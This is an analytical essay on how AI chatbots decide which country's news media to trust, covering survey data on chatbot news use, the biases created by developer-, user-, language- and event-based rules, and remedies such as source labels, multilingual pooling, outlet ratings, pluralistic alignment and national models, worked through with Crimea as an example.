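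20% of people trust news from chatbots, compared with 37% who trust most news. Among those who use chatbots, 44% trust them for news. Use and trust also rise together across countries. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reproduces a chart in which trust accounts for 81% of the variation in use between markets. Both are comparatively high in Nigeria, Kenya, India and South Africa, and low in Britain, Germany and the United States. The Institute's samples in the first four countries have usually consisted of younger English speakers, so the gap may be smaller in the population as a whole. If the gap is real, Americans are among the people least affected by an American developer's choice of which country's media to trust.

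Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% say they always or often follow the links to the original source, with 56% in South Korea and 26% in Denmark. The Decoder gives a figure of 4%, under a heading about almost nobody clicking through, but that is a share of everyone surveyed in 27 markets, only 9% of whom use chatbots for news. The survey relies on memory, so people may well overstate how often they click. Even by their own account, more than half of users don't usually look at the source, so they depend on the model to choose a good outlet and report it fairly.

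A third of users also ask chatbots how reliable a news source is. This use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free, and in Hungary and Romania, where people trust the news less. These users are asking a model whom to believe, which is the second part of epistemic power. The choice of country makes the most difference to the answer in the places where they live. A Hungarian who had asked about the portal Index before the 2026 election could have heard that it was a leading national news site or that it was one of Orbán's.

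### If models follow the developer's country

American news organisations gain most if models follow the mainstream media of the developer's country, because American companies make most of the popular chatbots. Part of this advantage showed up in early audits, where chatbots cited mainly American and British outlets. American officials probably gain too. If Bennett is right that the press takes its range of opinion from officials, then a model that follows the American press passes on that range to users in Managua or Belgrade. This is an inference from studies of newspapers, and researchers would have to test it on models.

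Local outlets lose readers and standing. Kerche and colleagues measured a drop in domestic links for local users in Latin America, but any resulting loss of income or influence for those outlets is again inferred.

Exiles and dissidents can benefit from this arrangement because American reporters will often listen to people whose own governments silence them, but the benefit goes to those with access to the reporters. The New York Times acknowledged in a 2004 review of its prewar reporting on Iraq that it had relied on Iraqi exiles who wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein. Iraqis still in Iraq who might have disagreed had no such access. A model trained on those articles would have learned the exiles' claims as American news.

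The same rule favours Beijing when the developer is Chinese. Mollema cites reporters who asked DeepSeek who the Chinese dissident artist Ai Weiwei was. It replied that it couldn't answer. For a user in Ghana, "the developer's mainstream" could mean Washington's range of opinion or Beijing's, depending on which app they use.

### If models follow the user's country

If a model trusts the mainstream media of the user's country, local outlets gain influence and users gain from reporters who know the place. The government also gains in proportion to how much of the press it controls, so Norway's would gain very little, while Orbán's would have gained a great deal. This is an inference from who owns the outlets, because studies of chatbots have mostly measured the effect of the question's language and not of the user's country by itself.

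Minorities tend to lose influence when a model is trained to trust their country's mainstream media, because those media mostly reflect the majority's view of them. If a Kurd in Diyarbakır asked a model trained to trust Turkish media why the government had removed an elected Kurdish mayor, the model would give the same answer as most Turkish channels, most of which have owners close to the government.

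If a developer sorts outlets by location, exiled journalists can lose the readers they write for. Meduza, a Russian news site that Russia banned as an "undesirable" organisation in 2023, works from Latvia. It would count as Latvian, so its Russian-language reporting would have more weight for users in Riga than for users in Moscow.

This rule also gives people in neighbouring countries different answers to the same factual question. If users asked how many Chinese soldiers died in the 2020 border clash with India, a model would give those in China the official figure and those in India the much higher estimates that Indian outlets published. Each government would gain influence over its own citizens and lose the little it had over the other country's.

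### If models follow the language's country

The evidence is strongest for this choice. In tests by Waight and colleagues, models gave more favorable answers about governments with less free presses when asked in the national language. In tests by Carragher and Carley, models asked in the national language cited state media more often. So governments that control the press in a language gain from this choice, and to some extent they already have.

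Their gain extends to people they don't govern, such as Russian speakers in Latvia and Kazakhstan and Hungarian speakers in Romania. Researchers didn't examine these users separately in the studies above, but the models respond mainly to the language of the question, so it is fairly safe to infer that the effect reaches them.

Meduza would be better off than under the previous rule because it would count as part of the Russian-language press, but it would compete with outlets inside Russia that together publish far more text. Taiwan's newspapers would be in a similar position within the Chinese-language press.

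Some languages, such as Kurdish, have no country of their own. Most Kurds live in Turkey, Iran, Iraq and Syria, so a model asked a question in Kurdish would have to pick one of these countries or fall back on English. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) argues that speakers of non-dominant languages face both of Fricker's injustices, because models may rank down, mistranslate or fail to recognise what these speakers write, and the training text may lack the concepts they need. The argument is plausible, and the BBC's Hindi articles that chatbots failed to find are a mild example of the first problem. We can only guess how often it happens to news in Kurdish.

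The obvious remedy, collecting more text in small languages, could also increase the influence of state outlets, which already supply a large share of what is online in some of those languages, including Turkmen and Uyghur. A developer who collected everything available in Turkmen would help people in Turkmenistan use the model in their own language, but would probably also help their government determine the model's answers.

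### If models follow the event's country

Reporters close to an event gain from this rule, wherever the user lives. N1 would reach people who had never heard of it. The government of the country where the event happens also gains, and the media of other countries lose influence.

The "event's country" rule is hardest to apply to disputes between countries. For Crimea, a model must first decide whether the peninsula is in Russia or Ukraine, which is what the dispute is about. That decision could affect what the model claims, since Li and colleagues found that reading only one government's outlets moved models towards that government's claims.

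People whom a government has harmed stand to lose the most. If a model followed China's mainstream media on Xinjiang, it would put the official denial above the testimony of Uyghurs who say they were in the camps. Many of the witnesses who can speak freely live abroad, so the rule would treat their accounts of their own lives as foreign sources. This is also an inference, but it assumes only that the model follows its developer's instructions.

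Choosing a different country doesn't always help the people who go unheard. If an American asks an American model about Flint's water in 2014, the developer, the user, the event and, more or less, the language all point to the United States. But the officials who didn't believe Flint's residents were American too.

### When "domestic" means the state

Many critics of American chatbots want domestic sources to count for more, as the governments at UNESCO did. Suppose a chatbot finds 100 pages about a protest, 60 foreign and 40 domestic, and the developer triples the weight of every domestic page. The domestic pages then count as 120 out of a total of 180. The table shows each group's share of the total before and after the change in three invented countries, which differ only in who publishes the 40 domestic pages.

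| Domestic press | State-controlled outlets | Independent domestic outlets | Foreign outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0% → 0% | 40% → 67% | 60% → 33% |
| Three quarters controlled | 30% → 50% | 10% → 17% | 60% → 33% |
| All controlled | 40% → 67% | 0% → 0% | 60% → 33% |

The change has the effect its supporters want in the first country, but in the third, the government's account grows from a minority of the evidence to two thirds of it.

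The middle country is the most like Serbia before the 2026 election. The independent outlets gain attention there as well, so an editor at one of them might welcome the change. But if the foreign press mostly agrees with those outlets, as the Associated Press did with the students, the side critical of the government falls from 70% of the total to 50%, because the outlets lose much of the outside support for what they report.

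The size of the effect in a real chatbot is unknown, but its direction is harder to avoid, because a rule that gives more weight to every domestic source also gives more weight to the state's outlets. A developer could instead triple the weight of only the independent outlets. Some of the power would then pass to whoever decides which outlets are independent, and Vučić's supporters and the students would choose very different ones.

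## What can a developer do instead of choosing one country's mainstream?

Like favouring independent outlets, most ways of avoiding a national default don't name a country but still require somebody to make a decision that the word "mainstream" used to hide. They are still worth having, because people can challenge a published rule much more easily than a preference that a model learned in training.

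### Naming the source and its country

The easiest change is to have the model name its source in the answer. "According to Tanjug, a news agency aligned with the Serbian government" gives readers a reason for caution that "according to reports" doesn't.

*Revealed* (2026), from the British think tank IPPR, calls for standardised "nutrition labels" on AI news. According to Press Gazette, the labels would explain how a tool selects its sources and give users more choice over their answers. IPPR put 100 news queries to four AI tools and analysed more than 2,500 links. ChatGPT used the Guardian in 58% of its responses and had no links to the BBC, while Google's AI Overviews used the BBC in 52.5% of theirs. OpenAI has a licensing agreement with the Guardian, but users who see the Guardian named in ChatGPT's answers can't tell whether the agreement helped to put it there.

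IPPR was mainly concerned with British news and who gets paid for it, but the same label could list each outlet's country, owner and who controls its editorial line. The label should appear in the answer itself, since most people who use chatbots for news don't usually follow the links.

A label can describe only the pages a model retrieved, not what it learned in training, such as official wording copied onto other websites. Labels may also affect the model, as the author's nationality did in Germani and Spitale's experiment.

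The main objection is that a label doesn't change which sources readers get. Readers who learn that all six sources are American know something useful, but they still don't have a Serbian one.

### Pooling sources from several countries

A developer could instead make every search cover several countries. The best evidence on this comes from a study of disputed territories. In *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) gave models Wikipedia passages in 49 languages about 251 territories. One setup used passages only in the language of the question, and another used passages in English and all the claimants' languages.

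The model Command-R gave matching answers to the same question in different languages 64.2% of the time without any passages, 74.3% with passages in the question's language and 78.7% with the multilingual pool. Across the same three conditions, its score for bias towards the country whose language was used fell from 28.7 to 12.2 to 5.9. But passages in one language lowered GPT-4o-mini's consistency from 78.6% to 71.7%.

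Wikipedia is an easy case because its editors everywhere are supposed to follow the same neutrality policy. When Li and colleagues later pooled state media, the answers became more consistent but agreed less with Wikipedia.

A pool can also be less varied than it looks. When the question was in English, almost 94% of the passages in the supposedly multilingual pool were too. A model can also interpret the same passage differently depending on the language of the question. Researchers gave GPT-4o a neutral English passage about the Spratly Islands, which six governments claim. It concluded that the islands belonged to Vietnam when asked in Vietnamese and to China when asked in Chinese.

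A developer can't avoid choosing one country's mainstream by relying on what the model already knows. *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 27 models on 155 topics, and every model produced a narrower range of claims than a basic web search. Retrieval widened the range, but more for some countries than for others.

The hardest part of pooling is deciding how much each country counts. Three reasonable rules give very different pools for an English question about Crimea:

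| Sampling rule | Share for Russia's side |
|---|---|
| Every article from the two countries' controlled outlets counts equally | 98% |
| Russia and Ukraine count equally | 50% |
| Every government that voted for or against the UN's 2014 resolution on Crimea counts equally | 10% |

The first figure is based on the English articles that Li and colleagues compared. The last is based on the vote of 100 to 11 and leaves out the 58 abstentions. The equal split gives any government half the pool just for making a claim, even though it looks fairest.

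### Rating outlets by published standards

Published ratings would let a developer select outlets without examining thousands of newsrooms itself. The Journalism Trust Initiative and English Wikipedia's list of "perennial sources" (sources its editors repeatedly debate) assess outlets in almost opposite ways.

Reporters Without Borders, which also publishes the press freedom index, started the Journalism Trust Initiative. According to the initiative's literature, about 130 media organisations, journalists' associations, companies and other groups wrote its standard under the European Committee for Standardisation. The standard calls for outlets to disclose their owners, funding, editorial policies and corrections procedure. More than 2,600 outlets in 135 countries use it to assess themselves, but only about 900 have published the resulting report, and fewer have gone on to an independent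 audit.

Wikipedia's volunteers started their list of source ratings in 2018. They discuss a source's record and place it in one of five categories, from generally reliable to blacklisted. The ratings can depend on the subject. Editors accept Xinhua for much factual reporting, for example, but not where the Chinese government has a reason to mislead.

| | Journalism Trust Initiative | Wikipedia's list |
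|---|---|---|
| What it rates | Openness and editorial procedures | Reputation for accuracy |
| Who rates | The outlet, then an accredited auditor | Volunteer editors, by discussion |
| How an outlet gets a rating | It applies | Editors argue about it often enough |
| Who is likely to be missing | Outlets that can't afford an audit or don't want one | Outlets that few English-speaking editors use |

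Neither method checks each story. A government-controlled channel could publish its owner's name and an exemplary corrections policy, then broadcast the ministry's script. The initiative's standard also covers independence, so an auditor should object, but it is much easier to inspect a written policy than to detect a minister's instructions given by phone.

Two ratings can also conflict without either being wrong. Wikipedia's editors consider Al Jazeera generally reliable, while the State Media Monitor classes it as state-controlled. A developer who excludes state-controlled outlets would therefore drop one that Wikipedia's editors accept.

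The strongest objection concerns who does the rating. The editors of English Wikipedia are a self-selected group who mostly read English, and a campaign group in Paris started the Journalism Trust Initiative. Some donors also consider certification when they choose which outlets to fund, according to the initiative. The initiative's *RSF and over 190 media outlets worldwide urge tech giants* asks technology companies to build the rating into their algorithms and make certified outlets more visible. If chatbots did this, a small newsroom in Novi Sad without the money for an audit could lose readers to a certified competitor that is no more accurate. A programme partly funded by the European Union offers grants for audits, which eases the problem but gives another institution a say in which outlets get certified.

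### Three kinds of pluralism

Researchers on "pluralistic alignment" want models to represent human disagreement instead of averaging it into a single view. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three versions. Suppose someone asks whether Serbia's students deserved to win the 2026 election.

- An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers together. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a public considers acceptable at a given time.
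- A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from whichever perspective the user requests, such as that of a student or a Vučić voter.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 55% of Serbs think the students deserved to win, it should say so about 55 times out of 100.

The distributional kind is useful for simulating an opinion poll but odd for a news chatbot, because each user would get one opinion, chosen more or less at random. It can also look accurate overall while being wrong about each group. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give the example of two equally large groups, where 80% of one and 20% of the other support a proposal. A model that swaps the two groups still gets the overall figure of 50% right.

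Steering lets users choose a perspective, which respects people who know what they want. But it can give a government's supporters the government's account on request. A developer would also have to decide which perspectives to allow, and offering "a Serbian view" would reduce a divided country to a stereotype.

Overton pluralism is the closest to what people usually want from a balanced answer. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured it with 1,208 Americans, 60 questions and eight models. Participants wrote down their own views, voted on one another's statements and rated how well each model's answer represented them. The researchers grouped people who voted alike, and counted a group's viewpoint as covered if its members gave an average rating of at least 4 out of 5:

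coverage = viewpoints covered ÷ all viewpoints found

On a gun control question with six identified viewpoints, an answer that represented two of them would score 0.33. The models averaged 0.39 across all the questions. Even if a viewpoint counted as covered when any of the eight models represented it, the score rose only to 0.69.

In an earlier study, models that covered more viewpoints also tended to seem more politically slanted (a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality). With only seven models, this is weak evidence, but it is plausible because a bland centrist answer can avoid offending anyone while representing very few people's views. The neutrality tests that OpenAI and Anthropic published therefore can't replace a test of coverage.

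Training can greatly improve a model's coverage of different perspectives. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), Fu, Son and Bogunovic rewarded a small model for matching a reference list of perspectives without repeating itself. The trained model scored 46.7 on average, compared with 27.2 for the untrained model when it was instructed to give several perspectives. It also beat a model with about seven times as many parameters. But more elaborate systems don't always help. In *VITAL* (2025), a test on health questions, plain prompting covered more values than a system that combined several specialised models.

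The reference list of perspectives is the weak point. In Fu and colleagues' data, a model wrote the perspectives and people reviewed them, so the model trained on that data learned to reproduce another model's version of a reasonable range. Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked people directly, but only English speakers in the United States. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works up to October 2026 and found no qualifying study of Overton pluralism that compared countries. None of the works they reviewed measured whether a model covers the range of views in Serbia, or how that range differs from Hungary's.

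*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models represent fewer perspectives when users reveal their beliefs. A model may therefore pass a test whose questions leave out the user's beliefs, yet give a narrower answer to someone who mentions supporting Vučić.

### Building a national model

A country that dislikes the defaults of foreign models can build its own. Switzerland's Apertus is an unusually well-documented example. Two public universities, ETH Zürich and EPFL, lead the project with the national supercomputing centre. They released the first models, trained on text in more than 1,000 languages, in September 2025. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version. The developers publish the weights, data, training recipes and a charter of the principles that guide the model's behaviour, so outsiders can check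 them.

This openness is an improvement on American and Chinese practice. If Apertus's answers favour one country's account of the Serbian protests, a researcher can search its training data for the reason. Researchers studying ChatGPT have had to guess what its training data contains from the phrases it can complete.

It is less clear that Apertus reflects a Swiss point of view. The project surveyed 163 Swiss residents about its charter. A representative sample of that size would include about one Romansh speaker, since Romansh speakers make up about 0.5% of the population. The model's training text comes from all over the world, so most of what Apertus learned about Serbia presumably came from outside Switzerland. The larger version of Apertus 1.5 also did not get the dedicated stage of charter training that the smaller one did.

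A national model doesn't necessarily know its own country best. *Apertus* (2025), the report on the first release, tests Swiss knowledge in English and the four national languages. The larger Apertus model answered 67.2% correctly, compared with 74.3% for Meta's Llama 3.3, which is the same size, and 70.0% for China's Qwen2.5. But the smaller Apertus beat the Llama model of its size, 63.1% to 60.0%. Xu and colleagues report that version 1.5 improves on nearly every benchmark.

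Apertus's training data also excludes pages from websites that ask crawlers to keep out, even if the pages were collected before the request. This is considerate to publishers, but it probably excludes some independent journalism, because independent outlets are more likely than state-controlled ones to block crawlers.

National models still treat the developer's country as the default, but the country is a different one. This may suit Switzerland, whose public broadcasters are editorially independent. A Hungarian model commissioned by Orbán's government would have raised a conflict between representing local views and giving the state control. IPPR has proposed a publicly funded AI news service led by the BBC. This would put a broadcaster in charge instead of a ministry, which seems safer, but only while the broadcaster stays independent.

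### Testing answers in every language

A developer can ask its model the same political questions in every language it serves and compare the answers. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) reports that GPT-4, when asked which country Crimea belongs to, answered "Russia" in Russian and "Ukraine" in Ukrainian. When told to answer as a UN peacekeeper, it said "Ukraine" in both languages. A developer who tested only in English would have missed both the discrepancy and the effect of the instruction.

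Answers are easy to generate, as the scale of Chupilkin's study suggests, but harder to judge. Li, Luo and their co-workers had GPT-4o label which country each Wikipedia passage supported, and its labels seldom matched those of human readers. They had human readers for only five of the 49 languages. A serious test would therefore need native speakers, preferably from opposing camps, to write some of the questions and read a sample of the answers. It should also include undisputed statements, to distinguish a political lean from a poor grasp of the language.

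The main objection is that matching answers can all be slanted, as DeepSeek's were when it praised China's political system in both English and Chinese. A model's answers could match in 112 languages because they all give Washington's view, or Beijing's. Local reviewers make this less likely, but when they disagree, the developer has to decide whether to change the answer.

### Who does Crimea belong to?

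Before choosing a method, a developer can work out what is open to dispute. *The Role of Large Language Models in the Recognition of Territorial Sovereignty* (2023) quotes the UN resolution, which affirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity within its recognised borders and described the 2014 referendum as "having no validity".

| Statement | Standing |
|---|---|
| Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and has governed it since | Fact |
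| The UN General Assembly backed Ukraine's borders by 100 votes to 11 | Fact, though the resolution doesn't bind governments |
| A state may not acquire territory by force | Settled international law |
| Crimea is therefore legally part of Ukraine | What most governments concluded; Russia rejects it |
| About 97% of voters chose to join Russia | Official result of a vote held while Russian troops controlled the peninsula |
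| Crimeans lawfully exercised self-determination | Russia's claim |

A short answer based on the law and the facts is that Crimea is legally part of Ukraine, but Russia controls it. The answer might read as follows under three of the alternatives.

A developer can have the model name its sources, as in this answer about Crimea: "Russia has governed Crimea since seizing it in 2014. That year, the UN General Assembly affirmed that Crimea is part of Ukraine. Russian state outlets say Crimea rejoined Russia after a referendum, while Ukrainian state outlets say Russia annexed it."

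A developer could pool Russian and Ukrainian state media equally. The model might then generate this description of Crimea: "Crimea is a disputed peninsula on the Black Sea. Russia governs it and Ukraine claims it. Officials reported that about 97% of voters supported joining Russia in 2014, when Russian troops were present."

**Overton pluralism.** "Most governments consider Crimea to be Ukrainian territory under occupation. Russia and a few allies consider it Russian because of the referendum. Some people accept Ukraine's legal claim but think a peace settlement should leave Russia in control. Others think no settlement should reward the seizure."

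The pooled answer contains only true sentences, but it leaves out the law and makes the two claims look equally strong. A different pool would give a different result. When given Wikipedia passages, which mostly supported Ukraine, GPT-4o-mini changed its answer from Russia to Ukraine. The named answer is better because it includes the UN, but it does so only if the model looks beyond the two governments' outlets.

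The Overton answer is the most informative about what people want, but also the easiest to misuse. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Under the second test, a government can make its claim count as reasonable by persuading its own public, which is much easier when it controls the press. They recognise the risk of false balance and suggest showing how much support or certainty each answer has. For Crimea, it would be better still to state the law and the facts first, and present a range of views only on what should happen next.

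### Who makes the choice instead

| Alternative | Who decides whose account counts |
|---|---|
| Naming sources | The search system selects them and the user judges them |
| Pooling | Whoever writes the sampling rule |
| Rating outlets | The rating body and its auditors or editors |
| Overton pluralism | Whoever decides which views are reasonable, or whom to survey |
| Steerable pluralism | The user, within limits the developer sets |
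| Distributional pluralism | Whoever selects the population |
| National model | The institutions that build it |
| Testing in every language | Nobody, until someone has to correct a difference |

Only testing avoids choosing a country altogether, because it doesn't produce answers. When a model does answer, its developer can avoid the choice only where the evidence doesn't depend on any country's press. For example, a model can report how Russia and Ukraine voted at the UN without trusting or doubting either country's newspapers, because the voting record is public and the same in both countries.
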